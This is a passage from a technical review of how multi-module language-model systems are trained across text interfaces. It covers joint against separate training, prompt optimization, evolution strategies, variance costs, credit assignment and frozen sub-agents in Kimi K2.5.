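They also repeated the training with one module left out each time. Training all three gave the best results on every set of questions. Leaving out the passage selector hurt the results least, apparently because the answer writer learned to compensate by ignoring irrelevant passages. But the three modules shared one language model, so it is hard to tell how much of each result came from the choice of modules.

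### Training one module inside a working system

Developers can sometimes get most of the benefit by training only one module. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system of four language-model modules. A planner chooses the next step and a tool, an executor uses the tool, a verifier decides whether to continue, and a generator writes the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained only the planner and gave every decision in a run the same reward, based on whether the final answer was correct.

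They tried four versions of the planner and tested them on six sets of search, mathematics and general-assistant tasks:

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, a much larger model, untrained | 44.3 |
| Small model, trained to imitate GPT-4o's plans | 19.5 |
| Small model, trained on the system's final results | 55.7 |

Training the small planner on final results helped about three times as much as replacing it with GPT-4o. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's plans worked much worse than not training it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the planner learning to copy words regardless of whether the plan succeeds, which leaves it unable to recover when a tool returns something unexpected.

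The planner also learned which tools suited which questions. On one set of medical questions, general Google searches fell from 66.2% of its tool calls to 10.9%, while Wikipedia searches rose from none to 59.8%. Only the planner was trained, so this isn't joint optimization. But what it learned depended on how those particular modules and tools behaved, just as the query writers at LG Uplus became dependent on their search tools.

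Modules can also be trained in turns. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes training a search agent while its retriever stays fixed, then using the agent's new searches to train the retriever, and repeating the cycle. Each stage is ordinary training of a single module, but after a few rounds the two have adapted to each other. A developer who checks only whether two modules train at the same time would miss this mutual adaptation.

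When the answering model is available only through an API, another option is to train just the retriever. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) does this, partly because training both models usually requires access to both sets of weights and a lot of engineering and computing. By contrast, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) gives the document ranker and the answer generator equal roles and trains both on a shared reward.

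### Joint training against separate training

Comparing a trained pipeline with an untrained one doesn't show that the modules had to train together. A developer could instead train one model to answer questions by itself, then use it in every role. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this alternative on math and programming problems.

They studied three ways of organizing the work:

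- In the voting system, three copies of a model answer independently and another module combines their answers.
- In the planning system, one module writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and another module writes the final answer.
- In the review system, one module answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with comments.

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, the largest with four billion weights, and trained each system with either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each role. Every role received the same reward, based only on the final answer.

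All 36 trained systems beat their untrained versions. But in the voting and planning systems, training one model by itself and then using it in every role worked at least as well as joint training. With a shared adapter, the largest voting system scored 11.6 points lower on mathematics when trained jointly than when built from a model trained by itself. Joint training did better only in the review system with separate adapters, on mathematics at every size and on programming at the two smaller sizes.

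With the middle-sized model, joint training with separate adapters raised the review system's mathematics score from 28.7% to 57.6%. A single trained model answering once scored 49.9%. The two modules developed a joint strategy in which the answering module finished its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and the evaluator sent unfinished attempts back for the answering module to complete on the next turn.

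Part of this advantage came from getting around a limit on the length of each reply. Allowing the single model one longer reply closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes. At those sizes, a simple rule that returned every unfinished answer also worked about as well as the trained evaluator. Joint training produced cooperation, but a developer could have got much of the benefit by raising the length limit. Zeng, Wu and colleagues also trained each system only once and did not give the alternatives equal computing time.

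Separate adapters usually learned faster than shared ones because the training method averages the loss over the words in each reply, so a ten-word verdict counts as much as a thousand-word solution. In the mathematics systems, the modules that wrote short verdicts therefore had a disproportionate effect on the shared adapter, while those that solved the problems improved slowly. Giving longer replies more weight made the shared adapter learn almost as fast as separate ones in the voting system where this was tested. The main method used by Ziems and colleagues also averages over each reply, but their whole-run version averages over all the words in a run, which may be one reason it did better.

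These results are evidence against the strong version of the barrier argument, but they fit the weak version better. In two of the three designs, training a single model separately would have worked at least as well, without running the whole pipeline thousands of times. Joint training helped most when the modules responded to each other over several turns.

Public information doesn't show how common joint training is at companies. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed public information up to May 2026 and found that Moonshot AI's Kimi was the clearest case of a model trained to coordinate others. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two programming tools, also run several agents in parallel, but the companies hadn't disclosed whether they train the agents to work together.

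### Searching for better prompts

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still optimize the whole system's score by changing the model's prompts. This works with commercial models because the developer writes the prompts and only needs to see the replies.

MIPROv2, the prompt optimizer in the comparison by Ziems and colleagues, first runs the program and saves examples of successful module calls. A language model then proposes several instructions for each module. Finally, the optimizer tries combinations of instructions and examples, scores the whole program with each, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose which combination to try next.

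The last stage is joint optimization because it evaluates the instructions for the query writer and the reader together. If each of two modules has six possible instructions and 12 possible sets of examples, there are 72 options per module and 5,184 combinations. Ziems and colleagues allowed only 12 trials, so the statistical model had to generalize from few results. Even so, prompt optimization raised Qwen's HoVer score from 60.6 to 69.3, close to the 71.0 from training the weights.

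MIPROv2 learns only from scores, which don't show what went wrong. A system called TextGrad instead passes written criticism backwards through the pipeline. As Lee and colleagues describe it, one language model compares the final answer with the expected one and writes a critique. A second uses the critique and the record of the run to write suggestions for each module, and a third uses those suggestions to rewrite the modules' prompts.

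For example, suppose the reader answers that cities stay warm at night because of home heating. The critique might be that the answer leaves out heat stored in roads and buildings. One step back, the comment might be that the passages were only about heating bills, and another step back, that the vague query "city heating night" caused this. The final step would add an instruction to the query writer's prompt to use scientific terms where possible.

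This follows the same order of steps as backpropagation, but each comment is a language model's guess about what caused a failure, whereas a derivative gives the exact effect of a tiny change. The guess may be wrong, and errors can build up as comments pass from module to module. Lee and colleagues note that the support for these methods is mainly experimental, with no theory of when they work, and that the extra model calls can be expensive. A related system, Trace, updates all the prompts in a single call, so it needs no chain of comments and the number of calls doesn't grow with the length of the pipeline.

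There is some evidence that written criticism can help modules coordinate. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each complete run and describe how each agent had helped or hurt. Another model then revised the agents' instructions, leaving their weights unchanged. After five rounds, two agents in a cooperative cooking game earned an average reward of 148.9, compared with 85.3 for TextGrad. On HotpotQA questions, the difference was smaller, at 60.2% against 57.3%.

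*GEPA* (2025) combines written reflection with evolutionary search. A language model reads records of the system's reasoning, tool calls and results, diagnoses problems, and proposes changes to the prompts. GEPA tests the changes and keeps a varied set of good candidates instead of only the one with the best average score, so a prompt that handles one kind of question unusually well can contribute to a later version.

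In a comparison, GEPA learned much faster than GRPO and finished with a substantially higher score, even though GRPO had 24,000 runs. It also beat MIPROv2 by more than 10%. One likely reason is that GEPA gets more information from each run. A grade of 0 gives GRPO only the fact that the run failed, while the run's record may show that the search returned nothing because of a misspelled name. A language model can turn this into a useful instruction after a single failure.

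Weight training is still useful, because a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. In most of the tests by Ziems and colleagues, optimizing the prompts and then the weights worked best. But GEPA's result weakens the claim that joint optimization across text must take too much compute, because that claim assumes every method has to learn from noisy scores alone, as GRPO does.

### Changing weights without derivatives

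Evolution strategies change the weights without using backpropagation at all. The developer adds a small random change to every trainable weight, runs the whole system, and records the score. After many such trials, the weights move towards the changes that came before high scores:

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $n$ is the number of trials, $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes and $\alpha$ is the step size. In trial $i$, the system uses the weights $w+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and receives the reward $R_i$. This is the score-function estimator again, but with randomly chosen weights instead of a randomly chosen message.

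The change makes it possible to train modules that never choose their words at random. Take the query writer that scores "heat" at 2.0 and "warmth" at 1.5 and always picks the word with the higher score. Suppose "warmth" earns a reward of 1 and "heat" earns 0, and a weight $w$, currently zero, is added to the score of "warmth". As before, the ordinary derivative of the reward with respect to $w$ is zero.

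With random changes of size 0.5, however, the writer chooses "warmth" in about 16% of trials. It does so only when $w$ increased, and the average estimate of the slope is 0.48. Evolution strategies therefore push $w$ in the right direction, whereas backpropagation would leave it unchanged. These strategies follow the slope of the average reward over nearby weights, and this average changes smoothly even though the writer's choice changes abruptly.

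To optimize two modules jointly, a developer changes the weights of both in each trial and uses the same final score for both. The method does not require word probabilities from either module, and it also works for a retriever that always returns its top passages.

The estimated gradient is noisy. In the example, estimating the slope for the one weight to within 10% takes about 580 trials without a baseline. A language model has billions of weights, and a single score reflects random changes to all of them at once. The total error in the estimated gradient grows with the number of weights, which is one reason to train a small adapter instead of the full model.

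Evolution strategies also require changing a model's weights and running the modified model. A company that sells only text replies doesn't allow this, so its customers can tune its model only through prompts. They can still place it between two modules of their own and use evolution strategies to train those modules.

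## How much more does it cost to train across a discrete boundary?

In the weak version of the barrier argument, a training signal can pass through text but is too noisy to be worth training on. The number of rollouts needed depends mainly on how many random choices each rollout contains, how many modules share the reward, and how often the system succeeds.

### Longer messages

The score-function estimator multiplies the reward by the gradient of the message's log-probability, which is a sum with one term per word. Each term averages zero given the words before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If a message becomes ten times as long and the reward stays equally variable, the variance of the gradient estimate usually grows about tenfold.

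Suppose a sender writes $T$ words and chooses each one from two options, $a$ and $b$, with equal probability. A single weight controls all the choices. The reward is 1 if the first word is $a$ and 0 if it is $b$, and the other words make no difference. With a baseline of 0.5, a one-word message gives the true gradient, 0.25, in every rollout. Each extra word adds or subtracts 0.25 at random, so the variance is

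$$0.0625\,(T-1)$$

Estimating the gradient to within 10% takes 900 rollouts for a ten-word message and 9,900 for a hundred-word message.

The noise in this example comes entirely from words that don't affect the reward. If the reward is instead the share of words that are $a$, every word pushes the weight in a useful direction. The true gradient is still 0.25, but the variance never rises above 0.125, and 200 rollouts are enough at any length.

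Language models produce a lot of text that may not matter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, gives typical lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem 10,000 to more than 30,000. An agent working through dozens of turns often uses more than 100,000. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so dozens of correct actions that follow a wrong tool call on the third turn get the same penalty as the wrong call.

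Most of these random choices happen inside modules. If a query writer reasons for 10,000 tokens and then sends a ten-word query, very little of its text crosses the boundary. The estimator also treats the boundary like the gap between two words of one model's reasoning, so merging the writer and the reader into a single model that wrote the same text would leave the noise about the same. The large compute requirement therefore comes from training on long sampled text with one final grade, which companies already do with single models.

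### What a missing gradient costs in theory

Mathematicians have calculated the price of optimizing with scores alone. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The optimizer adjusts $d$ numbers and tries to bring the average loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. Leaving out constant factors, the hardest problems of this kind need the following numbers of iterations:

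| What the optimizer observes in each iteration | Iterations needed |
|---|---|
| The gradient | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The loss at two settings, on the same example | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The loss at one setting | at least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

Comparing the loss at two nearby settings estimates the slope in one direction. The gradient has $d$ components, so covering them all takes about $d$ random directions. With only one setting, a high loss could mean that the setting is bad or that the example is hard. Testing both settings on the same example removes this ambiguity, much as a baseline subtracts the points that every message earns.

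Duchi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat the two-setting rate by more than a constant factor, or a logarithmic factor if the loss has sharp corners. The last row does not apply to linear losses, for which observing one setting at a time is nearly as good as observing two. Evaluating more settings per iteration, up to about $d$, reduces the number of iterations proportionally. The total number of evaluations stays about the same, but they can run in parallel. Nesterov (2011) had found a similar dependence on $d$ in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, where random search usually needs at most $d$ times as many iterations as standard gradient methods.

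For language models, $d$ is very large. The smallest adapter in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* had 3 million weights. If the two-setting rate applied directly, training that adapter from scores could take 3 million times as many iterations as training it with gradients, and the weak barrier argument would be very strong.

But the score-function estimator also uses backpropagation inside the sender, which computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of each word. It needs the scores only to estimate how good the words were. Suppose the single weight in the example above were a sum of a million smaller weights. Each small weight would get the same gradient estimate as the original, and 900 rollouts would still be enough for a ten-word message, whereas evolution strategies would have to search a million directions.

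The theoretical slowdown therefore applies most directly to evolution strategies, and even there it describes the worst case for convex problems. Training a language model is not a convex problem, and it may be easier in practice if only a few directions in the weights matter for the task.

### When derivatives do worse

Even if the developer had a gradient, it may not be useful in a long chain of steps, though comparisons like this depend on the assumption that it would be. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so the product can become enormous.

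If small differences in a process double at every step and the final reward stays between 0 and 1, the derivative of the reward with respect to the starting point can be around $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, after 50 steps. This derivative is correct, but it describes the effect of changes smaller than about $10^{-15}$. A slightly different starting point might give an equally large derivative with the opposite sign, and no realistic number of rollouts would average out values this large.

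The score-function method avoids multiplying the slopes. If a developer adds random noise of size 0.1 to the starting point, the estimate from each rollout is the reward multiplied by the noise and divided by $0.1^2$. Its standard deviation is at most 10, however many steps follow, so averaging 10,000 rollouts gives a standard error of at most 0.1.

In 2021 Metz and colleagues warned that gradients can explode in chaotic systems. In 2022 Suh and colleagues studied simulated robots, where contact between objects can cause sudden jumps. Derivatives on either side of a jump don't reflect the jump itself, so averaging them can give the wrong gradient. A score-function estimate includes the jump's effect.

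This matters most for agents that work through dozens or hundreds of steps. Replacing their text messages with vectors would let backpropagation run through all the steps, but it might not make training more efficient. A short pipeline with two neural networks has few slopes to multiply, so a pathwise gradient will often need far fewer rollouts, as it did for Havrylov and Titov's picture-describing agents.

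### Several modules with one reward

Suppose that $n$ modules each contribute a separate part to the reward, and that the parts are independent and equally variable. Only one part depends on what the query writer does. The other parts average out in the writer's gradient, but they still add noise to each rollout. If each part has variance $v$, the total has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}(r_1)+\dots+\mathrm{Var}(r_n)=nv$$

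Each module therefore needs roughly $n$ times as many rollouts as it would if the reward contained only its own part. If one module alone needs 1,000 rollouts, a system of five needs about 5,000. All five can learn from the same 5,000 rollouts, but each rollout calls all five modules, so training takes about 25,000 calls. Training each module on a reward for its own part alone would take 5,000 calls in total.

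Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, any method that relies only on a shared reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. They also found methods using local rewards for which the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 would multiply the examples needed by about 100 with a shared reward and by about three with local rewards.

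Better baselines can remove some of the noise. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) derived the baseline that minimizes the variance when several agents learn together. It made training more stable and significantly improved the results of two existing methods on simulated robots and the computer game StarCraft. In a pipeline, baselines help the reader more than the query writer, because only the reader's baseline can depend on the query and the passages.

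Real rewards often don't split into separate parts. Suppose a better query raises the chance of finding useful passages by 20 percentage points, but the reader answers correctly only half the time when the passages are useful and never otherwise. The better query raises the final success rate by just 10 points. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the rollouts needed to measure it, so training the query writer takes many more rollouts when the reader is weak, and fewer as the reader improves.

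Joint training also makes old rollouts less useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that agents learning Atari games could reuse old experience freely, whereas language model training often becomes unstable if the rollouts are even moderately out of date. In a pipeline, updating the reader can make the writer's old rollouts outdated even if the writer hasn't changed, because the same queries may now receive different grades.

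In small pipelines, the number of modules adds a manageable amount to the cost of training. Most systems that researchers have trained on a shared result have between two and five modules. The difference in cost between a 500-token rollout and a 100,000-token one could be much larger.

### Rare successes

A pass-or-fail grade is most informative when the outcome is hard to predict. If the system succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in each grade is

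$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The table also shows how often a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success and one failure, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout has the same grade.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of eight with mixed grades |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
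| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

Pipelines can make success rarer. If each of five modules is correct half the time, and the final answer is right only when all five are, the system succeeds about 3% of the time. The final grade then provides 0.2 bits of information per rollout, while separate grades for the five modules would provide 5 bits.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these amounts with those from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reinforcement learning rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a rollout on a long agent task may take a million tokens. Ord concludes that switching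 to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that it may learn less in either kind of training. Information also varies in usefulness, since whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment usually isn't. Grades for partial success could raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from them.

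Experiments show that a model can gain a lot from a small amount of feedback. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the grades contained about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The researchers predicted that a very small adapter could store all the information from such a run, and found that training an adapter with 3 million weights worked as well as training the whole model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics in a run that the researchers calculate used 5.3 million attempts. The grades for those attempts could contain at most about 660 kilobytes.

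The number of bits doesn't limit how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of choosing the best of eight finished training runs. This choice provides at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues, in reply to Ord, that pretraining provides far more bits, but most concern details that have little to do with the task, while the final grade is entirely about success. Its best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. It also notes that large gains can appear within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes within ten.

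The claim that the grade is "all signal" is harder to accept for a pipeline. In CoSearch, the final grade measured the right task, but it contained too little information about the ranking for the grade alone to improve the ranker.

### Finding out which module helped

One way to get more out of a final grade is to check what would have happened without a particular module. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested this with two language models. A Thinker writes some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver uses it to write the answer. The Solver also attempts the problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the difference between the two grades:

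$$\Delta=R_{\text{together}}-R_{\text{alone}}$$

When answers are graded 1 or 0, the Thinker gets 1 if its reasoning turned a failure into a success, −1 if it turned a success into a failure, and 0 if it made no difference. The Solver's reward instead combines the grades from working with the Thinker and working alone, because without a Solver there would be no answer to grade.

They compared this with giving both models the same final grade. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of problems, with GRPO in every case:

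| Model | MATH500, shared grade | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared grade | AMC23, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, at 5 to 11 of its 500 problems. The AMC23 results vary more, partly because each problem is worth 2.5 points. Li, Tian and colleagues trained each system once, and the counterfactual version used extra computation for the Solver's attempts alone. Another model, trained with a different optimizer, scored 84.4 on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0 with the shared grade.

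Li, Tian and colleagues' proof shows why the benefit might be small. The Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its grade acts as a baseline, and subtracting it leaves the Thinker's average gradient unchanged. Any benefit must come from lower variance or from how the method rescales the credit afterwards. The researchers show that the variance falls if this grade is a better baseline than zero, but GRPO already uses the group average instead of zero.

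A single attempt can be a poor baseline. Suppose the pair succeeds 60% of the time on a question, the Solver alone succeeds 50% of the time, and the results are independent. Subtracting the Solver's grade from the pair's grade gives an average squared difference of 0.5, while subtracting the pair's true success rate gives 0.24. Counterfactual credit is likely to be more useful when a group average is unreliable, for example because each later query in a pipeline follows a different first search.

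Another method is to train a model that predicts how much each module's output will help the whole system. Wu and colleagues do this in OPTIMAS, in four steps:

1. Run the system as far as one module and sample two possible outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the system several times with each output, and record which earns the higher average grade.
3. Train a language model to give the better output a higher score. This score is the module's local reward.
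4. Improve the module using its local reward, and keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test inputs.

Changing any module may make the local rewards inaccurate, so the method collects a few new comparisons and updates the rewards. Most of the trial and error takes place inside one module and doesn't require running the rest of the system.

The local rewards identified the better of two outputs 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on programming. GPT-4o, which made the same comparisons after seeing 20 examples, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. OPTIMAS used the equivalent of about 710 complete runs per system on average, compared with 790 for the prompt optimizer DSPy and 800 for TextGrad. On HotpotQA, OPTIMAS raised the score from 33.8 to 50.5 with about 2,000 runs, while DSPy reached 44.9 with slightly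 more runs.

Wu and colleagues tested REINFORCE on only one system, which recommends products. REINFORCE needed more than three times as much data as OPTIMAS and scored 21.9, while OPTIMAS scored 24.2. The untrained system scored 21.2, and REINFORCE's results varied by about 2.7 points, so it may not have helped at all. This supports the claim that the simplest method of training on a final grade can require a lot of data, but OPTIMAS needed less data and worked better on the same system.

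A learned local reward can also reproduce the quirks of the final grade. On HotpotQA, where the grade measures overlap with a reference answer, the local reward favoured short outputs, and the optimized prompt included an instruction to limit output length. Short outputs are reasonable for this grade, but they might not suit a user who wants an explanation.

Researchers have studied credit assignment between modules much less than within one model. Zhang found 56 methods for assigning credit in language model training, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and only four were for several agents. Zhang studied 42 of the methods more closely, and seven of those dealt explicitly with how one agent's actions change another's.

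Zhang also shows that even unlimited records of text and grades can be insufficient. Suppose an agent uses one tool when a website is in a certain hidden state and another tool the rest of the time, and always succeeds. A developer can't tell from the log whether the first tool would work better or worse than the second overall, because the log contains no failures and no record of the hidden state. To find out, the developer would have to restore the same state and try both tools, which is easy with a fixed collection of documents but may be impossible on the live web.

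### Why developers can often afford it

Training across text is practical mainly because developers usually start with a pretrained model. A writer that picked five words at random would almost never produce a useful query, but a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on sensible queries, so reinforcement learning only has to choose among those. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that reinforcement learning provides too few bits to teach a model language from scratch.

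If a pretrained system rarely succeeds, developers can first train it on examples of the task, as Chen and colleagues did. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% increases the information in each grade almost sixfold and gives GRPO about seven times as many mixed groups. Better pretrained models therefore reduce the cost of joint training even with the same training method.

Automatic grading also saves time. Ziems and colleagues ran each of their programs 36,000 times. If a person had needed five minutes to grade each result, grading would have taken 3,000 hours per program. Software can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code much faster. A language model can grade some other tasks, though it may make mistakes.

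The training used about 3.7 seconds of processor time per rollout. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, all 36,000 rollouts would cost about $112.

The weak barrier argument is more convincing for slow tasks. If each rollout took an hour, running 36,000 of them one after another would take about four years. A thousand copies of the system could finish in 36 hours, but the developer would still pay for 36,000 hours of use. Tasks that need human grading or physical experiments are harder to run in parallel.

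Ord suspects that, with so little information to learn from, models will become very good at the tasks they practise but gain little on others. If that is right, a developer can practically train a pipeline jointly for a common task that can be clearly graded, such as answering questions from documents, but would have to repeat the training for each new kind of task.

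## When does the training signal fail to cross?

Noise increases the compute needed for training, but a developer can reduce the noise by averaging more rollouts. More rollouts don't help if a module's average update is exactly zero. The score-function formula shows when the average update is zero.

### Four ways to get no update

Take the earlier sender with one weight $\theta$, which sends message $a$ with probability $p$ and message $b$ otherwise. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the average rewards that follow, its average gradient is $p(1-p)\,[r(a)-r(b)]$. The update also depends on two choices by the trainer: the step size $\alpha$, and the share $k$ of the downstream reward that counts towards the sender's training. The average update from that reward is

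$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\;k\;p(1-p)\,\big[r(a)-r(b)\big]$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $k$ is 1, $p$ is 0.5, and the reader answers correctly 60% of the time after $a$ and 50% after $b$. The average update is then 0.0025. It can be zero only if one of the factors is zero:

| Factor | When it is zero | What would restore the update |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | The module is frozen | Unfreezing the module |
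| $k$ | The module gets no credit for what happens downstream | Crediting it with the downstream reward |
| $p(1-p)$ | The module always sends the same message | Drawing messages at random during training |
| $r(a)-r(b)$ | The reward doesn't depend on the message | Training on tasks where the message matters |

If words, tool calls and vectors led to the same rewards with the same probabilities, the update would be the same for all of them, because no factor in it depends on the type of message.

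A frozen module still has a gradient, but the optimizer does not apply it. A module that gets no training signal from downstream can learn from its own reward, such as a relevance score for a ranker. A query writer that always picks its highest-scoring word gets no update, and one that samples its words gets very small updates when it is nearly certain of them. When its preferred word has probability $p=0.999$, the update is about 250 times smaller than at $p=0.5$.

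The reward stops depending on the query if, for example, the reader ignores the passages and answers from memory. The writer's update is then zero only on average. If the reader is right half the time whatever the query, individual rollouts still change the writer's weights, which drift at random.

The gradient is also zero at a local optimum. In that case the signal has crossed, and the module has already used it.

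Long messages, shared rewards and rare successes can make the average update small and individual estimates of it unreliable, but they don't make the average zero, so more rollouts still help. If every run in a GRPO group fails, that group's update is exactly zero, but the next group may contain a success.

Whether an interface is discrete or smooth doesn't determine whether a component gets a zero update. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a language model that receives vectors from an agent trained by self-play. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model and the component that produces the vectors, but the self-play agent stays frozen, so it learns nothing from the final reward even though it is connected to the language model by vectors rather than words.

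### Kimi K2.5's frozen sub-agents

Moonshot AI froze part of a much larger system, described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). An orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents and gives each a written assignment. The sub-agents work in parallel, using search and other tools, and return their results. The orchestrator then continues the task or writes the answer.

The training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved earlier in training. The training objective leaves out everything the sub-agents write, so the formula with one term for each trained module keeps only the orchestrator's. The orchestrator's reward still depends on how the sub-agents respond to its assignments, so the training signal crosses text even though the sub-agents don't learn from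 it.

The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part of the reward is for creating sub-agents, because otherwise the orchestrator may settle into doing all the work itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards completed assignments. The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The Kimi Team gradually reduced the weights on the first two parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

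They also limited the number of critical steps, a total that includes only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator spends one step creating three sub-agents that take 10, 4 and 4 steps, the stage takes 11 critical steps. Dividing the same work evenly, with 6 steps for each sub-agent, would reduce that to 7. The orchestrator therefore has to learn how long these particular sub-agents take.

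The table compares the full system with K2.5 working as a single agent:

| Test | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the system also reached given scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. But the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp exaggerates the benefit of the sub-agents. A single agent scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the system with sub-agents, when the software discarded its accumulated history to make room for more work. The Kimi Team designed its own test to favour parallel work. None of these comparisons includes trained sub-agents, so they show that freezing sub-agents can work well, but not that it works better than joint training.

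The Kimi Team says it froze the sub-agents to avoid unstable training and ambiguous credit, since the final result doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. With the sub-agents frozen, the same assignment leads to the same average result throughout training, so the orchestrator doesn't have to learn to work with sub-agents that keep changing.

Both reasons concern the difficulty of joint training, so the case supports the weak version of the barrier argument. Moonshot had a method that could train through the text interface, but judged that training both sides would cause too many problems. The separation comes from its decision to leave the sub-agents' weights out of the optimizer, which it could reverse without changing the interface.

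### Have others trained both sides?

Kimi's public descriptions of its later systems don't report a change. *K2.6 Agent Swarm* and *Agent Swarm*, a help page that covers the newer K3 model, both name PARL as the training method for systems of up to 300 sub-agents. In *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Kimi compares the arrangement to a football team in which the players are "frozen" and only the coach trains. Kimi (2026) announced K3 without explaining how it trained the orchestrator and sub-agents. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning on agent tasks but not training the orchestrator and sub-agents together.

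Some other developers have made the same choice. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained on performance, cost and plan quality, with frozen executors treated as part of the environment. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes one trained on both feedback from sub-agents and a reward for the final result.

However, *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a lead agent and its sub-agents together, all running on one model with four billion weights. Every agent in a run received the same advantage, based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. On WideSearch, the trained system scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for the untrained model in a multi-agent system. *WideSeek-R1* averaged the training loss over the agents in each run, so the lead agent couldn't increase its influence on training by creating more sub-agents. Moonshot handled the same problem with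 an extra reward.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, addressed the ambiguous credit directly. They also trained the main agent and sub-agents together, but a language model judged each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. This judge saw the correct answer and the evidence the sub-agent had found, but not the team's final answer. The judgement then determined which rewards the sub-agent could receive:

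- A helpful report gets credit if the team succeeds and no penalty if it fails.
- A harmful report gets a penalty if the team fails and no credit if it succeeds.
- A neutral report gets the same advantage as the team.

This method sets $k$ to zero for selected reports. A sub-agent that finds good evidence in a failed run gets no update from that run, instead of one that would discourage useful work. On BrowseComp, accuracy was 2.49 percentage points higher than with joint training on shared credit, and the number of critical steps fell by 24.5%. Training required an extra judgement for every report.

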